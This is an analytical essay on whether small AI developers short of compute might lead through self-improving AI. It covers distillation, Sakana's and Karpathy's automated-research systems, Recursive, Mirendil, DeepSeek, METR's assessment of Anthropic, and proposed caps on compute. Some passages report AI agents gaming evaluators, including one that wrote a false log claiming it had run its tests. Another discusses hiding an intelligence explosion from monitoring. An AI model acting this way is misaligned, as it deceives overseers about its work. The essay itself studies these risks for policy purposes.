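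Distillation may not be enough for a small developer that wants to lead. Lambert recalls that a version of Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent therefore went too far in saying that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", a remark reported in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). But Anthropic owned both Sonnet and Opus and had plenty of compute for everything else that Sonnet needed. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

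Copying and self-improvement can also support each other. If distillation did reduce a tenfold gap to just over threefold, a developer trying to overtake the leader would need methods just over three times as good as the leader's, rather than ten times, and betting on self-improvement would look much less hopeless. This calculation is optimistic, because a developer can't distill an ability that no model has yet. To go beyond the frontier, it would need to run its own experiments and reinforcement learning with a tenth of the leader's chips.

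Losing access to the leading models would give a small developer a stronger incentive to pursue self-improvement, because distillation would become a worse alternative. Leaders can keep their best models to themselves, as Epoch AI points out, or offer them only to selected customers. If they sell access more widely, distillation is hard to stop. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market in which Chinese customers pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price for Claude, partly because the middlemen sell the conversation logs to model developers. Uren thinks the brief American export controls on Fable and Mythos probably would have stopped distillation, but only by stopping nearly everyone from using the models.

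Even a developer with no access to closed American models could learn from open ones. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of post-training its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so losing access to the strongest ones might matter less than it seems. An investor writing on Interconnected expects losing the shortcut to be a temporary setback for Chinese labs, and to hurt independent ones more than large technology companies, which have valuable data from their other businesses. The independent labs would then have the most reason to look for their own methods, but less money to do so than Alibaba or ByteDance.

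## What small and large developers are doing

If a shortage of compute pushes developers towards self-improving AI, those with few chips should be putting a larger share of their effort into it than well-funded labs are. Several small developers have published systems that rewrite code, tune the training of small models or edit themselves. None of these systems is clearly a closed loop of self-improvement, and the labs with the most compute have gone further in using AI to build its own successors.

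### Sakana AI's self-editing agents

Sakana AI developed the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025 with researchers at the University of British Columbia. The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of working versions. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive and has that agent study a task it failed and edit its own code. It then tests the new version on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source software. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The useful edits included finer tools for viewing and changing files, and a routine that generated several fixes and chose the best.

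According to the research paper, a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000, which a university group could afford. But the language model inside the agent, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. In October 2024 Anthropic had reported 49 per cent for the same model on a similar set of tasks, using a few simple tools that its engineers had written. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with poor tools and improved to about the level that people had already reached, so the fixed model may well have limited its progress. Some agents also cheated, including one that wrote a false log that made it look as though it had run its tests.

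ShinkaEvolve, from the same year, uses language models to evolve programs that solve a given problem. After trying only 150 programs, it slightly beat the previous best result for packing 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. It also produced a new formula for training mixture-of-experts models that keeps a model from sending most of its work to a few of its parts. That formula could improve a later language model, but Sakana AI did not use it to train a new model and then have that model run the search.

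Sakana AI's plan lists recursive self-improvement as a future step, the third of four phases, after models designed for agents and an "AI Scientist" that does research from start to finish. The company's case for needing little compute is not fully consistent. It credits ALE-Agent, which beat 804 human entrants in a programming contest, with "massive inference-time scaling", but a few paragraphs later writes that the agent won "not by burning more inference".

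### Automated research on very small models

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who created nanochat, released a program called autoresearch. A coding agent edits the training script of a very small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. Karpathy left it running for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, and these also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Even if he had rented eight H100s for the whole run at $2 an hour each, they would have cost less than $800.

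The nanochat research was cheap and useful, and it included a check that the gains held at a modestly larger scale. But the agent that proposes the changes is a large commercial model, and nanochat is far too weak to replace it, so nanochat does not yet improve itself.

Recursive, a start-up founded by former leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and other labs, has built a more elaborate version. Its system handles every step of an experiment, from the first idea to checking the outcome, and uses what it has found to pick the next one. It follows many lines of research for long periods. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the best results so far on three benchmarks: training a small language model on a fixed budget, the GPT-2 speed contest, and making low-level chip code faster. According to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration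 with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, the system beat a record that people had spent two years improving, and did better than a live effort by people and AI working together.

The speed-contest result suggests that a better-organised system can get further than the agents METR tested on that contest, which levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. But all three benchmarks give a clear score quickly, and two of them involve tiny models. Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026) reports that Recursive also found its system kept trying to game the evaluator, so making the evaluator harder to fool became part of the work. That would be much more expensive for a frontier model, since a misleading score might come to light only after a large training run.

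Recursive has few chips only by the standards of the largest labs. It raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, as Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Recursive*. The amount raised is more than four times what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. Sakana AI had raised about $379 million by November 2025.

### One researcher and a team of agents

Mirendil, another start-up, announced in October 2026 that one researcher working with AI agents had built a model in three and a half months for under $10 million. The company had raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026), so the model cost less than a twentieth of the money raised.

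Mirendil's small team is more remarkable than its small budget. If all $10 million had gone on H100s at $2 an hour, running at a quarter of their peak speed, it would have paid for about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Anyone with $10 million could afford a training run of that size, but until recently one person could hardly have written and debugged the code for it in a few months. Mirendil's model is therefore better evidence that AI saves labour than that it saves compute, and a developer short of chips mainly needs to save compute. The model's value for money also depends on whether the $10 million includes failed runs, purchased data and the cost of running the agents.

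Mirendil aims more directly than the other small developers at a closed loop, in which a model builds a better model. *Mirendil building the system that builds systems*, a page by Kleiner Perkins, one of Mirendil's investors, describes a lab that trains frontier models to be exceptionally good at AI research.

| | What the AI improves | What does the next round of research | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
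| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools and code | The edited agent, with the same model inside | No, the model stays fixed |
| ShinkaEvolve | Programs for a set problem | The same language models | No |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | Training code for a very small model | The same coding agent | No |
| Recursive's system | Training code for small models, and chip code | The same system | No |
| Mirendil's model | A new model | The new model, if Mirendil's plan works | Not yet |

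### DeepSeek and the limits on chips

DeepSeek is the standard example of a developer that became efficient because it was short of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips and had never been money. That December, DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips.

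The company's researchers developed several methods that reduce computation or memory:

- Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model stores about earlier words. DeepSeek reported that its V2 model needed 93 per cent less of this memory than its previous large model.
- A mixture of many small experts lets V3 use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.
- Calculating mostly with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones, makes training faster and saves memory.
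- A new training schedule sends data between chips while they are calculating, and sets aside part of each chip to handle the traffic.
- In reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimisation compares several attempts at the same problem, so there is no need for a second model to judge them.

Only the fourth method is clearly a response to the H800's slow connections. The others would save money at any lab, and developers with plenty of chips have since used some of them. This is roughly what Acemoglu's theory predicts. Scarcity changed some of the engineering, but it is harder to tell whether it caused the more general discoveries, which DeepSeek might have made anyway.

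DeepSeek's famous $5.576 million training cost covers V3's final training run, including post-training, which took 2.788 million H800-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data, according to DeepSeek's technical report. It also omits salaries, idle chips and the cost of owning a cluster. If V3's final run made up the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at MiniMax or OpenAI, the R&D compute behind V3 would have cost $25 million to $58 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in all. Any data that DeepSeek distilled from American models would also have saved it money, which these figures don't show.

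Even so, the final run was efficient. Meta had used 30.8 million hours on the faster H100 to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, about eleven times as many chip-hours as V3 needed, and V3 did as well or better on most benchmarks. But Llama was not the most efficient American model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 nearly matched the performance of American models seven to ten months older at a lower cost. Amodei thought this was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, but it is fair to expect a later model to cost less to train, even at a lab with no shortage of chips.

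DeepSeek's record supports the claim that a developer with restricted access to chips can find good methods, but its researchers found them through ordinary efficiency research, without a self-improvement loop.

### Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic already uses Claude to help develop the model that will replace it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic considers this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* reports that Claude has written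 over 80 per cent of the company's code and can make training code about 52 times faster, though a speed-up that large depends a good deal on how slow the original code was.

METR has made the only detailed outside assessment of how this affects the pace of progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

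The main published measurement, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of it. If that is right and the pace has doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, so people are still essential to improving the models.

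Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the case is stronger with the redacted evidence than the public evidence suggests. That may be right, but METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain.

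Researchers must have sped up by much more than the overall pace. Cotra (2026) does the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted parts.) Progress depends on both training compute and algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Research labour then has to become four to nine times as productive, if labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, as in the Cobb–Douglas formula. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates the productivity gain at roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

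The two figures agree, but both are uncertain. Cotra's depends on the assumed formula, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's result is weak evidence that labour can replace at least some compute, since Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. This is only modestly encouraging for a small developer, because Anthropic's researchers had billions of dollars' worth of chips for testing their ideas, and the details of what held them back are redacted.

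Faster progress by the leader also puts followers at a greater disadvantage. If a developer stays seven months behind while the leader's pace doubles, its models end up about twice as far behind in capability.

### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI reported that its coding agents' share of research compute rose 100-fold in six months. That figure doesn't show how large the share became, but the share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. The median researcher's use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

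OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by mid-August the top tenth of the company's research staff by token use were each using more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day at public prices, over ten times as much as the median researcher. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked, whereas before June they had worked less in total than people. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although the available compute had also grown a lot. OpenAI says it has achieved its goal of an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

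If half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 goes to R&D, that is about $68 million a day. If 1,500 people in the research organisation used an average of $2,000 worth of coding agents a day in August, that would be $3 million a day, or a little over 4 per cent of R&D compute. The share would be lower if the tokens were valued at what they cost OpenAI to produce. The headcount and the average are guesses, but Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that use has been doubling about every month, so even a 4 per cent share could become large within months.

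People still direct the work. Agents did very little high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November update, agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in the software that runs models. A small developer that relied on agents would need people who can do the tasks that agents fail.

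OpenAI has no surplus of chips either. In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model at the time, and the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59 per cent in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. A lab that reassigns its chips that quickly has plenty of uses for more effective compute, and so has a strong incentive to find better algorithms.

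### Publicity and missing failures

Most of these reports come from organisations that benefit when people believe them. Recursive announced its $650 million in May, published its results in June and signed the $410 million Amazon deal in July. That month, its chief executive, Richard Socher, told a conference about a machine that would eventually make nearly all of humanity's future inventions, and called it a personal version of going to Mars (Socher (2026), in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*). GV, a lead investor, describes the first goal in *Recursive Superintelligence* as a system with the abilities of "50,000 PhDs", which is far more than the three benchmark results demonstrate.

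The investors include Amazon, which rents out chips, and the AI chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia invested in both Recursive and Mirendil, and AMD invested in Recursive. These companies presumably don't expect self-improving AI to reduce demand for their products.

Small developers also have little reason to announce a self-improvement loop that failed. In February 2025, Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer could make chip code 10 to 100 times faster. Users soon found that some of the code wasn't faster, and the company admitted that the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. Sakana AI does not include this project among the six it lists as background to its new laboratory, though it does acknowledge that self-modifications can pass benchmarks and then fail in real use. There may be many unpublished attempts for every published success, so the successes can't show how often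 a small budget is enough.

Large labs also have reasons to exaggerate, especially when they have shares to sell, but Anthropic has a reason to be cautious too. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the company's risk report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. So a start-up's figures may well be too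 high, while a large lab's could be too high or too low.

### Which group puts more of its budget into self-improvement

The large labs are far ahead in spending. Recursive's Amazon deal comes to about $137 million a year if it runs for three years. Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. It would match Recursive's deal by devoting 0.35 per cent of its compute to self-improvement, and it almost certainly devotes more.

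The scarcity argument is usually about emphasis, though, which is better measured by the share of its budget each developer spends on self-improving AI. There are no public data on that share for either group. Cunningham and colleagues list how labs divide R&D spending between people, data, experiments and AI researchers among the biggest unknowns in the field. Epoch AI's estimate of how OpenAI divides its compute between R&D and customers is too coarse to help. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. The check would not have revealed the share anyway, because AI can speed up both kinds of research.

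Recursive probably spends a larger share of its budget on self-improvement than Anthropic, because its founders set it up to do so. But investors and researchers chose it for that purpose, so it doesn't represent developers with little compute. If there were 100 such developers with equal budgets, and three spent 90 per cent on self-improvement while the rest spent 2 per cent, their average would be under 5 per cent. That is less than the share at a rich lab that spends 6 per cent, even though the three specialists would get nearly all the attention. A fair test would include MiniMax, Zhipu, university groups and the many start-ups that only adapt other people's models.

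It would also need an agreed definition. The share is small if it counts only the compute that runs coding agents, but it would by now include much of what a leading lab does if it counted every experiment an agent helped set up. A workable measure might be the compute used to run AI researchers and the experiments they carry out with little human direction, divided by all R&D compute.

People at the specialist firms seem to have been interested in self-improvement before they were short of chips. Harsh Mehta, a founder of Mirendil, started Anthropic's work on automating AI research before leaving, according to Kleiner Perkins. Recursive's founders also came from large labs, and four of its employees helped write the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. These people may have left because a small company can stake everything on one risky idea, as a developer far behind the frontier should in theory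 be willing to do. But at least in Mirendil's case, the work began inside a well-funded lab, before compute was scarce.

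## What the argument changes in forecasts based on compute costs

Outsiders can't see much of what the leading labs are doing, but they can roughly estimate what the labs' training runs cost. Forecasters use that cost to judge who can reach a capability and to predict when someone will. Governments can also track the chips. All of these methods rely on assumptions about small developers that the scarcity argument puts in doubt.

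### What each use assumes

Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors in compute to develop dangerous capabilities, like any others, before smaller developers do, so for a while only a few organisations would have them. The leading labs could use that time for defence, for example by having their best models find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

This assumes that small developers wait for training to become cheaper. If one of them built AI that cut the cost much faster, there might be little time to prepare defences. Even without self-improvement, large labs may not be the first to develop dangerous capabilities, because some dangerous models may be small. AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. They add that a better model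 may not help defenders, since even a very capable one might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

Some forecasters predict when a capability will arrive by estimating how much effective compute it needs and when spending and efficiency together will supply it. If they project the largest lab's budget, small developers don't affect the date unless they reach the capability first or the large labs adopt their methods. Small developers matter more for what happens after a capability is first reached. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that can help novices make biological weapons. If efficiency improves quickly, novices could soon afford to train such a model themselves.

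Governments can monitor compute because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that a data centre with 100,000 such chips is easy to find, and that one with 10,000 probably is too. It treats 1,000 as uncertain and says that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Monitoring only the large clusters works if nobody can do anything dangerous with a small one.

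### From $1 billion to $1 million

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today. It will cost $1 million once training is a thousand times as efficient, which takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln *g* years if efficiency improves *g*-fold each year. The last column of the table also accounts for better chips, which have been increasing computing per dollar about 1.3-fold each year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years, with chip prices fixed | Years, with better chips |
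|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 20-fold | 2.3 | 2.1 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 billion rents 100,000 H100s for about seven months, and $1 million rents 100 of them for the same time. So the same thousandfold gain moves the training run from a cluster that is almost impossible to hide to one that inspectors might never find.

The answer is most sensitive to the annual rate of efficiency gains when that rate is low. Raising it from 1.5-fold to twofold shortens the answer by seven years, while raising it from tenfold to fiftyfold shortens it by little more than one. Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval for efficiency gains, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, gives answers from ten years down to less than two.

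The $1 million also pays only for the final training run. At the labs with published estimates, final runs used between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute. If the share were similar here, a developer that had to develop the methods itself would need roughly $4 million to $10 million.

### Which rate to use

This calculation should use the catch-up rate, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has reached it. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates this rate from models released between 2023 and 2025. For each score on a general index of AI capability, it tracks the smallest training compute that had reached that score so far. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but the rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The essay's forecast for the following year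 was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

A commenter objected that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable, and that developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. Even so, the commenter thought threefold a year was too low an estimate for catching up, and expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold in a year.

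Developers can catch up quickly partly because they can copy the leaders, but copying won't take them past the frontier. The relevant rate for a developer's own discoveries is how much more they let it do with the same budget each year. Nobody has measured that rate separately, but even with everyone's discoveries included, very small models have gained only about 1.3-fold to 2.2-fold a year. Over three years, a tenfold annual gain compounds to a thousandfold, while a 1.5-fold annual gain compounds to 3.4-fold. A forecaster who credited a small lab with the thousandfold gain when comparing it with the leaders would be counting the leaders' work as the small lab's advantage over them.

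Using a small-scale rate for a frontier capability causes the opposite error. Josephson points out that multi-query attention showed little benefit in the small models of 2019 but became important in much larger ones. A forecast based on a rate measured only on small models would miss gains like that and overestimate how long the $1 billion capability will stay expensive.

Past rates of cost decline at the frontier may be too high for these forecasts, because they include gains from the switch to the transformer. A $1 billion run today already uses a transformer, so that switch can't lower its cost again.

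### Three separate forecasts

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a capability that costs $1 billion today will cost $1 million in three years, but the leading labs will be further ahead by then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a growth rate of fourfold a year for Anthropic's compute spending. If a leading lab's spending on its largest run grew at that rate, it would rise 64-fold in three years. Combined with the efficiency gains, this would give the lab 64,000 times its current effective compute, while a developer spending $1 million would only just have reached the lab's current level.

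If the cost falls threefold a year, the same total fall takes 6.3 years, and the leader's largest run would by then cost about $6 trillion. Nobody could pay that, so growth in spending would have to slow well before then, and the leaders would advance mainly through better methods.

We can therefore predict fairly safely that a small developer will reach *today's* frontier some years from now. That forecast requires a catch-up rate, an estimate of the developer's budget and reason to think that the leaders' methods and outputs will keep leaking out. The evidence on all three is decent, though the rate is very uncertain. The forecast can come true without anyone building self-improving AI.

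Overtaking the leaders is much harder. To make up for a hundredfold compute gap in three years, a small developer has to improve its efficiency relative to the leader's by a factor of 4.6 every year, or 18.6 if the leader's compute grows fourfold a year while its own stays the same. Forecasting that small developers will do this takes more evidence than a series of cheap models that match last year's best. The evidence would have to compare individual developers over time and show small ones pulling ahead in efficiency faster than large ones could copy them or buy more chips.

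A small developer might also start a self-sustaining acceleration first, even with weaker models than the leaders'. Good evidence of this would be several generations of AI trained on a fixed amount of compute, each finding improvements faster than the one before. There would also have to be a reason the large labs, with their stronger models, hadn't started one earlier. Starting first wouldn't guarantee winning, because an acceleration running on a hundredth of the compute might be slow enough for a rich lab to notice it and start its own.

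An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how much this last forecast depends on cost. The original poster argued that an AI company could hide an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the AI research and progress accelerates very quickly. The poster thought secrecy would be easier with a small human team directing thousands of AI workers, because a company can monitor AI workers completely and erase their memories. One commenter took this scenario to imply that capability would jump suddenly and that several isolated developers might manage such a jump. The commenter doubted both and would "naively expect" any sudden gains to go to the largest actors.

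The post's author replied that progress could be gradual inside a company and still look sudden from outside, and that perhaps three developers might attempt an intelligence explosion at once. Neither made a detailed case about small developers, but the author had guessed that an intelligence explosion might cost anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main scenario. The lowest figure is about half of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year, while only the richest labs could afford the main scenario.

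The commenter also pointed out that if only one or two firms could do it, governments might only need to police those firms. Most plans to monitor compute rest on the same hope, which fails if the true cost is near the bottom of the range. The post lists enormous data centres, visible from space, among the obstacles to secrecy, but a $70 million project wouldn't need one.

### A cap on training and limits on research

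Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, take the erosion of compute limits very seriously. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be built safely, which might take decades.

| What a developer wants to do | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Train a model with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
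| Train a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring, using only approved methods |
| Train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Train an existing model further, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Run a cluster larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in a monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The ban would apply even to models that a lab with little compute can afford, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

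The agreement would also restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, on training across scattered clusters, and on better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think the cap on chips would fail without it. If efficiency improves threefold a year, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years to keep the same protection. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut training compute 7.2-fold, or about two years of normal progress.

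A cap would put every lab in the position of a low-resource actor. The scarcity argument would then apply more directly than it does to MiniMax or Zhipu, because no lab could buy a larger training run at any price. If research were not limited too, better methods would be the obvious way to a stronger model. Even a limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. But the labs that had the most compute before the cap would also have the most researchers to work on better methods, so they might threaten the cap more than small developers would.

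Labs would also keep their existing models. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought the models of the time didn't obviously speed up AI research enough to matter, so inspectors could focus on whether chips were training new ones. METR's later assessment of Anthropic suggests this is no longer true. If governments signed the agreement now, a lab could respect the cap while thousands of copies of its best model looked for ways to train the next one with less compute. To prevent that, inspectors would have to check what the models were working on, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder than spotting a training run.

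### Would a cap be enough by itself?

Forethought replies that a cap would erode more slowly than the threefold rate implies. If most past improvements were scale-dependent, much of the measured gain came from making training runs larger, which a cap would prevent. A hard cap would then work better than Scher and colleagues assume, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

Forethought estimates that today's biggest training runs use around 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap would match one of those after about four years. It would take eleven years if efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, and two if it improved tenfold.

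Eleven years is still short for an agreement meant to last for decades. Even if efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would multiply by about 190,000 over thirty years. Forethought's correction may therefore only delay the need for limits on research, unless progress slows further once training runs stop growing. The evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale also comes mostly from pretraining. Better data seems to help small training runs at least as much as large ones, so a cap on compute would do little to stop progress from better data.

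The *AI 2040* plan would slow algorithmic progress while letting the largest runs grow to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought also thinks plans like this would be less effective than they seem, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements harder to miss. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat the older designs by a factor of perhaps 100 instead of 1,000, which would still be enough for somebody to notice.

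None of this helps if the danger comes from a new paradigm, because researchers have measured scale dependence only in LLMs and their predecessors. Scher and colleagues think other paradigms would probably need far less compute, and that the agreement would not be robust if one of them worked. For example, if Steven Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, the agreement would require a developer to report the training run (about 2 × 10²² FLOP) but would leave the cluster of roughly ten H100s unmonitored.

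A cap would also make Ryan Greenblatt's objection to Byrnes, that a rich lab would get an inefficient version working first, less reassuring. Large labs couldn't legally try the new method at full scale, so the world might lose the early warning an inefficient version would give. Limits on research are the only part of the agreement that could stop this kind of AI before anyone trained it, and officials could extend them to brain-inspired AI if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. But officials would have to recognise the right line of research before it worked, when it might still look obscure.
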